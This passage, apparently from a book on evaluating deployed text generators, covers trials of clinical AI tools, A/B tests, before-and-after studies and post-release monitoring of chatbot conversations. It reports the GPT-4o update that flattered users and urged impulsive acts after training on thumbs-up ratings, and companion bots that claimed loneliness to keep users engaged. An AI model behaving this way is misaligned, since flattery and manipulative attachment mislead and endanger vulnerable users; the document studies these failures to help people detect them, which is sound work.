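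Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The result changed direction because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the AI group could look worse overall even if officers with the tool did better at every clinic. Such imbalances arise easily when a trial randomises 103 officers rather than thousands of individual patients. The number of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool, while the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. NPR's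 *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

Assigning officers also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If each officer sees *m* patients and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a divisor of 1.5, which makes 9,691 patients equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A co-author told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

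The panel also rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the tool clearly improved the ratings. With AI Consult, the odds that a diagnosis was rated appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for treatment plans were 1.71 times as high. A hospital that used only these ratings would have concluded that the tool made patients better off, which the trial could not confirm.

The officers' reactions to the advice may explain part of the gap. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the model issued a red warning and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A newer, better model than GPT-4o would not solve this problem unless its advice was also more convincing or easier to act on.

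Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. The trial began four days after the period that Korom and colleagues studied, so its control group probably included officers who had recently used AI Consult. They may have retained some of what they learned, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning had fallen from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That is a small share of the 9,691 patients, but there were only 196 treatment failures, so the missing outcomes could bias the result in either direction.

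Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, the model's fee of 4 cents per patient works out to $8 for each treatment failure prevented, not counting staff time or the cost of running the software. An inexpensive tool can therefore be worth using even if its effect is too small for a trial of this size to detect, as long as it doesn't cause harm. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

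Researchers can avoid differences between patients by comparing two decisions about the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic assessed the plans without knowing which were written after the feedback. This design needs far fewer patients than comparing separate groups, but each patient can receive only one plan, so it cannot show which plan leads to better health. Health workers who expect feedback may also write a less careful first draft, which would make the feedback look more useful than it is.

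### What a study without a control group can show

Before running a trial, researchers often check whether a system works at all in the intended setting. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Each patient's doctor received the conversation and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice looked dangerous.

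The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, although they made clarifying remarks to three patients. In one case, AMIE had described a past operation as one still to come. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers took the final diagnoses from the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%).

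This is good evidence that patients can use such a chatbot before an appointment. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and most of the others dropped out because of technical or procedural problems. The study also found practical obstacles that would not show up in a simulation. In 16 of 60 completed questionnaires, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the material. The patients trusted AMIE less than actors playing patients had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential.

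Without a control group, however, the study cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Doctors said their patients arrived well prepared, but people who volunteer for a study may prepare well anyway. The participants were younger than the clinic's other urgent patients and needed a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed. By the rule of three, even if none of 100 conversations was dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only to similar patients under similar supervision.

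The 90% figure is also not completely independent of AMIE, because doctors could read its suggestions before they made a diagnosis. In 57% of the cases where they had read them, they thought the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis against which the researchers later scored it. Its accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though somewhat lower than in the rest.

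The same problem affects the comparison between AMIE and the doctors. Physicians who did not know the source rated the two sets of diagnoses as similar in quality, and the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors had AMIE's notes as well as the patient's record and a physical examination, so the comparison does not show how they would have done without AMIE. Researchers could test this with a trial in which only a random half of the patients talk to AMIE before seeing the doctor.

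A system that does something nobody did before may have no obvious comparison. Reiter gives the example of software that alerts bank staff to news about companies that have borrowed money. Its evaluators classified 3,500 alerts and found that 23% contained new and relevant information. Staff must therefore read about four alerts to find a useful one, but this figure doesn't measure whether the alerts help the bank make better loans.

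### An A/B test of translated reviews

Because the two versions in an A/B test run at the same time, a holiday or a sale affects both groups equally. Assignment is automatic and the outcomes are already in the logs, so the groups can be much larger than in most clinical trials.

Reiter describes a 2016 study by Russell and Gillespie that compared two machine translation systems for an online shop's customer reviews, one customised for the shop and one generic. The researchers randomly showed one or the other translation to 88,106 visitors who needed it. Visitors who read the customised translations looked at more pages, put items in the basket more often and made 8.7% more purchases, and all three differences were statistically significant. For example, if 3% of visitors had bought something with the generic system, an 8.7% increase would mean about 26 more buyers in every 10,000 visitors.

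The result is strong evidence that the customised system increased sales at this shop. It does not show that the translations were more accurate, although that is a likely explanation. A system that softened complaints about poor quality might also increase sales, but disappointed customers might then return more items. The shop could check by comparing how many items the two groups returned.

A/B tests can also be run badly. If hotel staff received generated drafts for a random half of their messages, they might copy good phrases into the other half, which would shrink the difference between the halves. The hotel could avoid this by randomly assigning staff instead of messages, as in the Kenya study, but would then need more messages. Another common mistake is to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they are significant. Someone who checks a test of two identical versions five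 times, with a 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner.

Companies also tend to report A/B tests too briefly for readers to judge them. Reiter quotes a paper on software that learns delivery locations, which reports a 14.68% improvement in precision. The company extended the software to 10%, 50% and then 100% of its traffic, and saw improvements at each stage. At 100% no control group was left, so the last improvement presumably came from a comparison with an earlier period.

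### Why A/B tests did not stop the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. Four days later OpenAI was withdrawing the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

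The update had looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations (pre-release tests without real users), including those of the model's behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model seemed "slightly off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the case, the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy, and the positive A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead.

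OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the offline tests were not broad or deep enough to detect it. OpenAI concluded that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals". Nothing in its account suggests that the random assignment failed. The tests may well have measured correctly how much people liked the new version, but they did not measure whether it was good for them, and testing more users would only have made the first measurement more precise. For example, a user who asks whether to quit a job on impulse may like an encouraging reply but regret acting on it a month later.

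The way OpenAI trained the update made the A/B tests even less likely to reveal the problem. Training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. It also admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company therefore trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then tested it by much the same standard. If users approve of flattery, both training and testing will favour a flattering model, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

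OpenAI afterwards said it would block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. These changes would make it easier to act on a tester's doubts, but "slightly off" is too vague to weigh against a favourable A/B test. A team can ask testers for examples and use them to define an outcome to measure. If the examples show the model praising bad plans, reviewers who do not know which version they are reading can count how often each version does so in a sample of conversations.

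The team can also extend the test by keeping each user on the same version for several weeks, then asking whether they acted on the advice and how it turned out. This would delay a release, so a company that updates its model often might reserve longer tests for updates that change the model's personality or training signals.

### Customer support before and after a new tool

A before-and-after study is often the only design available, because a company has introduced a tool for everyone at once. The company records an outcome, introduces the tool, gives staff time to get used to it and records the outcome again. The simplest version assumes that nothing else relevant changed. But workloads vary with the season, staff gain experience and customers ask about different things. Companies also tend to introduce tools when a problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad month is likely to be followed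 by a better one even if the tool does nothing.

Braun's study of customer-support software, mentioned earlier, illustrates the problem. The company studied arranges energy contracts and received up to 1,200 customer emails a day. It introduced a new email program with software that recognised an email's topic and urgency, looked up the customer's data and suggested a template for the reply. The software did not write any text itself, so the case applies to generators only by analogy, but companies often introduce generators for the same purpose, to help staff answer faster.

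Braun gave staff eight weeks to get used to the new program. He then measured the average handling time in three ten-day periods.

| Period | Language features | Emails opened per day | Average handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 486 | 3 min 19 s |
| During | On | 546 | 2 min 39 s |
| After | Off | 677 | 2 min 25 s |

Without the last period, when the features were off, the company would have credited them with saving 40 seconds per email. But staff became another 14 seconds faster in that period, probably because they had more emails to answer.

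The features may still have saved time, despite the results from the last period. If handling time fell in a straight line as the number of emails rose, staff without the features would have taken about 182 seconds per email at the middle period's volume. With the features they took 159, a saving of 23 seconds. If staff instead became faster by the same amount each period through practice, the expected time would be 172 seconds and the saving 13. Both estimates rely on only two periods without the features, and we cannot tell which assumption is right. Braun's conclusion that there is no clear evidence of an effect on handling time is therefore more accurate than saying that the features had no effect.

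Switching a tool off again also shows whether it helped only if its effect disappears with it. Staff who have learned from a generator how to phrase a difficult refusal will keep phrasing refusals well without it. Results after the switch-off would then look as good as those from the period before, and the company would wrongly conclude that the generator had not helped.

The software's accuracy on test emails was 0.85 for priority and 0.90 for topics, but the results by topic in the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* imply that it chose the right topic for only 195 of 259 emails, or 75%. The 0.90 is higher because Braun scored each topic separately, which counted correct answers several times. Of the 195 emails, 133 belonged to the category "other", which tells staff little about how to reply. The software correctly identified a specific topic in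 only the remaining 62, about 24% of all the emails. Even if it saved 20 seconds on each of these, the average time per email would fall by only about 5 seconds.

The software did change who waited. Urgent emails got a first answer sooner when the features were on, while the average wait for low-priority emails rose from 300 to 491 minutes. The features did not make staff answer faster, so moving some customers up the queue moved others down. Some of the longer wait may have come from the greater number of emails, which cannot be ruled out because Braun reports waiting times only for the first two periods. An A/B test that randomly switched the sorting on for some emails would not have isolated its effect, because the same staff answer all the emails and each urgent email moved forward would delay emails in the other group.

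Asking the staff would not have settled whether the software worked. In a survey of the 19 employees who took part, 59% wanted to continue with the features, 11% preferred the new program without them and 30% wanted the old system back. But when they were asked whether they were more productive without the features, their answers averaged almost exactly neutral. People can reasonably prefer a tool that makes work more pleasant, but a company that bought it to save time would have to decide whether that benefit is worth the price.

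### Summaries of medical consultations

Moramarco used a before-and-after design to study software that summarises medical consultations, and Reiter describes the study in detail. Moramarco first calculated how long 20 clinicians spent writing summaries of real consultations. Once the software was in service, he measured over seven months how long the same clinicians spent correcting its summaries. Correcting took 9% less time than writing. He also had 20 clinician-written summaries and 20 corrected ones checked for errors, and found slightly fewer in the corrected ones.

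Following the same clinicians removes one important confounder, because some people write much faster than others. Seven months is also long enough for the novelty to wear off. But no clinicians continued without the software during those months, so nobody knows how writing time would have changed without it. In Braun's case, handling time fell by 27% between the two periods without the features, three times as much as the 9% here. The settings differ, and a seven-month average fluctuates less than a ten-day one, but ordinary changes in workload or patients could still produce a 9% change. Twenty summaries of each kind are also too few to show reliably that one kind contains fewer errors.

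Reiter doubts that a saving of 9% would justify the cost. If a clinician took three minutes per summary and wrote 30 a day, the saving would be about eight minutes a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the software and on whether the clinic can use the time, for example to see another patient.

### Strengthening a before-and-after study

A team can make such a study much more convincing by measuring a group that does not get the generator over the same two periods. Suppose hotel staff who receive a generator go from 200 seconds per reply to 150, while colleagues at another hotel without it go from 190 to 160. The staff with the generator improved by 50 seconds and the others by 30, so the best estimate of the generator's effect is 20 seconds:

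(150 − 200) − (160 − 190) = −20.

This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the generator, though they can start at different levels. The team can test this assumption by checking whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months. If one hotel was already improving faster, the assumption is doubtful.

A company that wants to give everyone the generator can still choose at random who gets it first. A chain of 12 hotels, for example, could introduce it in two randomly chosen hotels each month for six months. The hotels still waiting provide the comparison, and a busy season affects hotels with and without the generator alike. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial in which some hotels never get the generator, and it often costs little extra because few companies can train all their staff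 in the same week. By the sixth month, however, every hotel has the generator, so the company can compare hotels only over the first five months. If harm takes longer than that to appear, the company has to leave some hotels waiting longer.

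## Monitoring a generator after release

Once every hotel in a chain has the generator, no comparison group is left, but the team still has reason to keep monitoring because some harms are too rare for a trial to detect reliably. A harm that affects one user in 50,000 has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a trial of 5,000 people, but it would harm about 200 people in a service with ten million users.

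Other harms build up over weeks or months. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, point out that a long series of affectionate or flattering replies may do harm even when a single one would not. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compares conversations in which signs of distress come close together with ones in which users reveal them gradually while talking about work, study or personal matters. All six models fell short of support workers' standards in some conversations. The gap between the two kinds of conversation was smaller for the two Claude models than for the others, but even they met the standards in 68% to 97% of the concentrated conversations and only 59% to 87% of the dispersed ones.

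Reiter observes that harm also often arises in complex situations the developers did not anticipate. For example, people use general-purpose assistants as counsellors, even though the developers did not design them for that role. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a British survey of 2,028 people in which 33% said they used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

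### What each source of evidence misses

A random sample of conversations includes people who would never complain, so it is the best starting point for estimating how common a problem is. But if 0.15% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 2,000 of them can expect to find only three. The sample also gives more weight to people who chat every day, so a team that wants to know what share of its users run into trouble has to sample users instead. Transcripts also rarely show what people did after closing the app.

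Complaints are easy to collect and can arrive early. Monika Ostroff objected to Tessa's advice about snacks months before Maxwell's screenshots led NEDA to switch the chatbot off. But people complain only about what they notice and dislike. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates each day what share of the content people view breaks its rules. These estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. One likely reason is that some people don't report content they went looking for. Similarly, someone with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot for a strict diet and gets one may not complain.

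Public databases of AI incidents miss far more, because they mostly collect news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for cases in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of those 12 described individual cases, and the others were safety tests or stories about many users. Such databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

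A rising count of incidents can also mean that more people use chatbots or that journalists give them more attention. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated use and harm separately. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations of this kind in 2024 and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations, with bad responses in 4 million. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

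The totals are probably much too high because they rely on failure rates from OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), those rates do not represent ordinary use. The fall in the share is more credible, since an error of the same proportion in both years would cancel out.

Follow-up surveys can measure what happens after the conversation, but some participants drop out, as they did in the survey of Character.AI users. These surveys also depend on people recognising the cause of what happened to them. For example, someone who didn't see a doctor because a chatbot advised against it may report only that their symptoms got worse.

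Interviews and focus groups can uncover harms that no survey question covered. Reiter recommends both, along with thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages by topic and look for recurring patterns. He expects such findings to become more important as new models quickly make measurements of old ones out of date. But a few dozen interviews can't show how common a problem is. People may also keep quiet in a group about subjects like self-harm, for which individual interviews work better.

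### How large-scale log analysis works

No team can read millions of conversations, and few users would want it to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to study conversations without having staff read them:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
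2. The program groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group. Another check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
4. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. This is weaker evidence than 5,000 separate checks would be, because the conversations formed far fewer groups and each group was one chance for a leak. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that one identifying detail in a group's summary could connect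 a person to a sensitive subject such as anxiety medication, and recommends caution in publishing summaries.

Grouping conversations can reveal problems that no single one shows. Clio revealed a network of accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam through requests that each looked harmless. Tamkin and colleagues also used it to find faults in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had been flagging résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. But because Clio detects patterns across many conversations, it is little use for finding a single extreme case, and its developers say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts.

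Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they might regret. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk, to the user's grasp of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

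More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. A figure as small as 0.076% depends heavily on how often the model confuses neighbouring levels, which this test does not measure.

OpenAI published its first estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025.

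| Possible sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rate was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

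These percentages describe the state users appear to be in, not how often ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made undesired responses in such conversations 65% to 80% less frequent in real use. Experts differ on what counts as undesired, though, and clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's updates from February and May 2026 give no new estimates of how common these conversations are. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change intended to catch risks that emerge across several conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use if a serious safety concern arises later. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm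 to others. Because OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases, they don't measure how often real conversations go wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.15% of a service's conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 harmful ones and 9,985 of the 998,500 harmless ones. Only about 12% of those 11,335 flags would be correct. A team that used the share of conversations flagged, 1.13%, as its estimate of the share that are harmful would overestimate the harm more than sevenfold.

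The team can correct the estimate if it knows the classifier's error rates. Let *π* be the true share of harmful conversations, *r* the share of harmful ones that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of all conversations flagged is then *q* = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *π*, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

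*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here it gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0015, the correct 0.15%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the team thought the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate the harm at 0.26%, and if it thought the rate was 1.1%, at 0.04%. To measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations. Dobi and colleagues therefore pay particular attention to false alarms. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the estimate also becomes unstable when *r* is close to *f*, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

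*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that the error rates must also come from conversations like those the team is monitoring. A classifier's false-alarm rate on invented crisis conversations may be quite different from its rate on ordinary questions about breakfast.

Using the classifier only to decide which conversations people read is often more efficient. Suppose the team reads one in ten of the flagged conversations and one in 100 of the rest, about 11,000 in all. It can expect to find about 135 harmful conversations among the flagged ones, each standing for ten, and one or two among the rest, each standing for 100. This gives an estimate of about 1,500 harmful conversations per million, with a margin of error of roughly 320, compared with 720 if the team had read 11,000 conversations at random. Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method, sampling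 more heavily from content that many people see and that its models consider risky, then dividing by each item's chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling.

Reading some unflagged conversations is essential, because a low number of flags can mean that the classifier misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that monitored a commercial AI agent and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, but the true defect rate could not be known without human checks.

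Error rates also vary between languages, so comparing flag rates can rank languages in the wrong order. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations are harmful in each of three languages. In the first, the classifier has the error rates above and flags 1.13% of conversations. In the second, it raises three times as many false alarms and flags 3.1%. In the third, it catches only 20% of the harm, raises almost no false alarms and flags about 0.03%. The third language looks the safest, although the classifier misses the most harm there. Clio sorted topics accurately in several languages, but judging harm is harder, and the moderation systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested did it badly in some languages. The team needs native speakers to measure the error rates separately for each language.

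### Checking flags against what happened to users

All these corrections use a person's verdict on a transcript as the truth. But that person is still judging text, usually without knowing who the user was or what the user did next. So even a perfectly corrected figure measures only how many conversations a careful reader would consider harmful.

Akpinar and colleagues accept this limit and look for risky behaviour by the chatbot instead of harm to the user. Their detectors search for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely, or presenting itself as better than human company. The best detector uses a simple classifier to select suspicious replies, which a language model then judges. On test replies labelled by a person, 86% of its flags were right and it caught 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. The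 researchers had chosen those replies to include many positive cases, so the share of correct flags could be much lower in ordinary traffic.

About 76% of the detector's flags were right on real conversations from Replika, a companion app. When used alone, the language model often flagged replies in these conversations for claiming to have a body, and many of those replies contained stage directions from role-play. Whether a role-played "hug" is harmless fiction or encourages an unhealthy attachment depends on the user, so it can't be judged from the reply alone.

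In conversations involving delusions, the behaviours clustered. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do so. A run of flags is therefore more informative than a single flag, but Akpinar and colleagues say only a separate study that followed users over time could establish which patterns predict harm.

A team could run such a study by asking a random sample of users for permission to link their conversations to their answers to a short questionnaire a few weeks later. If 10% of the users with flagged conversations say they feel worse, compared with 4% of the others, the flags help to find people at risk. If the two figures are the same, the classifier may be detecting a harmless style of conversation, or the questionnaire may ask about the wrong outcome.

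Even a large difference would not prove that the replies made people feel worse, because people who are already struggling are more likely to have the conversations that a classifier flags. Asking about users' well-being at the start and comparing those who began in a similar state would reduce this problem. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the generator would reduce it more.

Sometimes users report the outcome in the chat. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality. Other users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. Users also gave riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so immediate approval is no substitute for follow-up,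 as the GPT-4o update had already shown.

The analyses by OpenAI and Anthropic are observational studies without a comparison group. Some people would plan suicide whether or not they had a chatbot, so we can't tell from OpenAI's 0.15% whether ChatGPT makes such plans more or less common. Log analysis is better at measuring how often a product fails to meet a fixed standard, such as giving a crisis number to everyone who mentions suicide, because the standard replaces the comparison group.

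Trends in user feedback also need careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This coincided with the release of new Claude models, but a change in which users send feedback could also have caused the increase.

### Who outside the company can see the data

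Outside researchers can rarely check these figures because the companies hold the logs. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data even when doing so would serve the public. Their own published results leave out business customers.

Researchers therefore depend largely on conversations that users hand over or make public. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied personal conversations linked to delusions. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 705 conversations from a larger collection by the same project, which other researchers can apply to use. The Replika data consist of excerpts that 1,038 people posted on Reddit. WildChat contains more than half a million conversations from people who received access to OpenAI's models through the project that collected the data.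 These collections can show how conversations go wrong, but not how often, because people who share a breakdown or post a striking exchange are not typical users.

The law has made the data only slightly more accessible. Mengesha and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell authorities about serious incidents, but nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a handful of leading developers and to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they would not cover dieting tips on a helpline. The EU law also requires monitoring after release but prescribes no method of analysis. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, draws on three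 workshops and a literature review and records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

An organisation that uses another company's generator needs a contract that gives it the transcripts, or at least the right to have an independent reviewer sample them, and advance notice of any change to the generator. NEDA says it had no such notice before Tessa began to write new answers.

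### When to change or withdraw a generator

The strength of evidence a team needs depends on what it will do with that evidence. If only 12% of flags are right, showing a helpline number after every flag may still be reasonable, since a mistaken flag does the user little harm. Suspending accounts or alerting relatives would wrong far more people than it helped. Akpinar and colleagues advise against using flags to judge individual users at all, and Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

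One confirmed reply that crosses a safety limit can be enough to justify withdrawing the whole product, as it was for Tessa. A change in a rate is harder to interpret. At Pinterest, the employee on duty gets an alert when the weekly change is large enough to detect reliably. The system then relabels the same sample, and experts examine the items that most affected the result before the company accepts the change as real.

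A team shouldn't always wait for such a check. Suppose a helpline's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, each with a different person, and a complaint suggests that a new version tells one in 200 of them to fast. If the complaint is right, about 50 people will get this advice during a ten-day investigation. Even if the team thinks there is only a 20% chance that it's right, the expected number is ten. Going back to the previous version for those ten days would do little harm by comparison, if the team has kept it ready for use and has no similar complaints about it.

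The team should set ceilings for both the rate of harm and the number of people harmed, because a growing service can harm more people even as each conversation becomes safer. It should repeat its earlier tests when the underlying model changes, the product adds a language or a new group of users arrives. A new classifier can also make measured harm jump, so the team should run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations before concluding that harm has changed.

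Withdrawing a generator can also hurt people. Akpinar and colleagues note that blocking content outright can drive users to less restrictive services. NEDA was closing its helpline, so people who lost Tessa could not simply call the helpline's staff instead. A team that may have to switch a generator off should arrange beforehand where its users can go for help.
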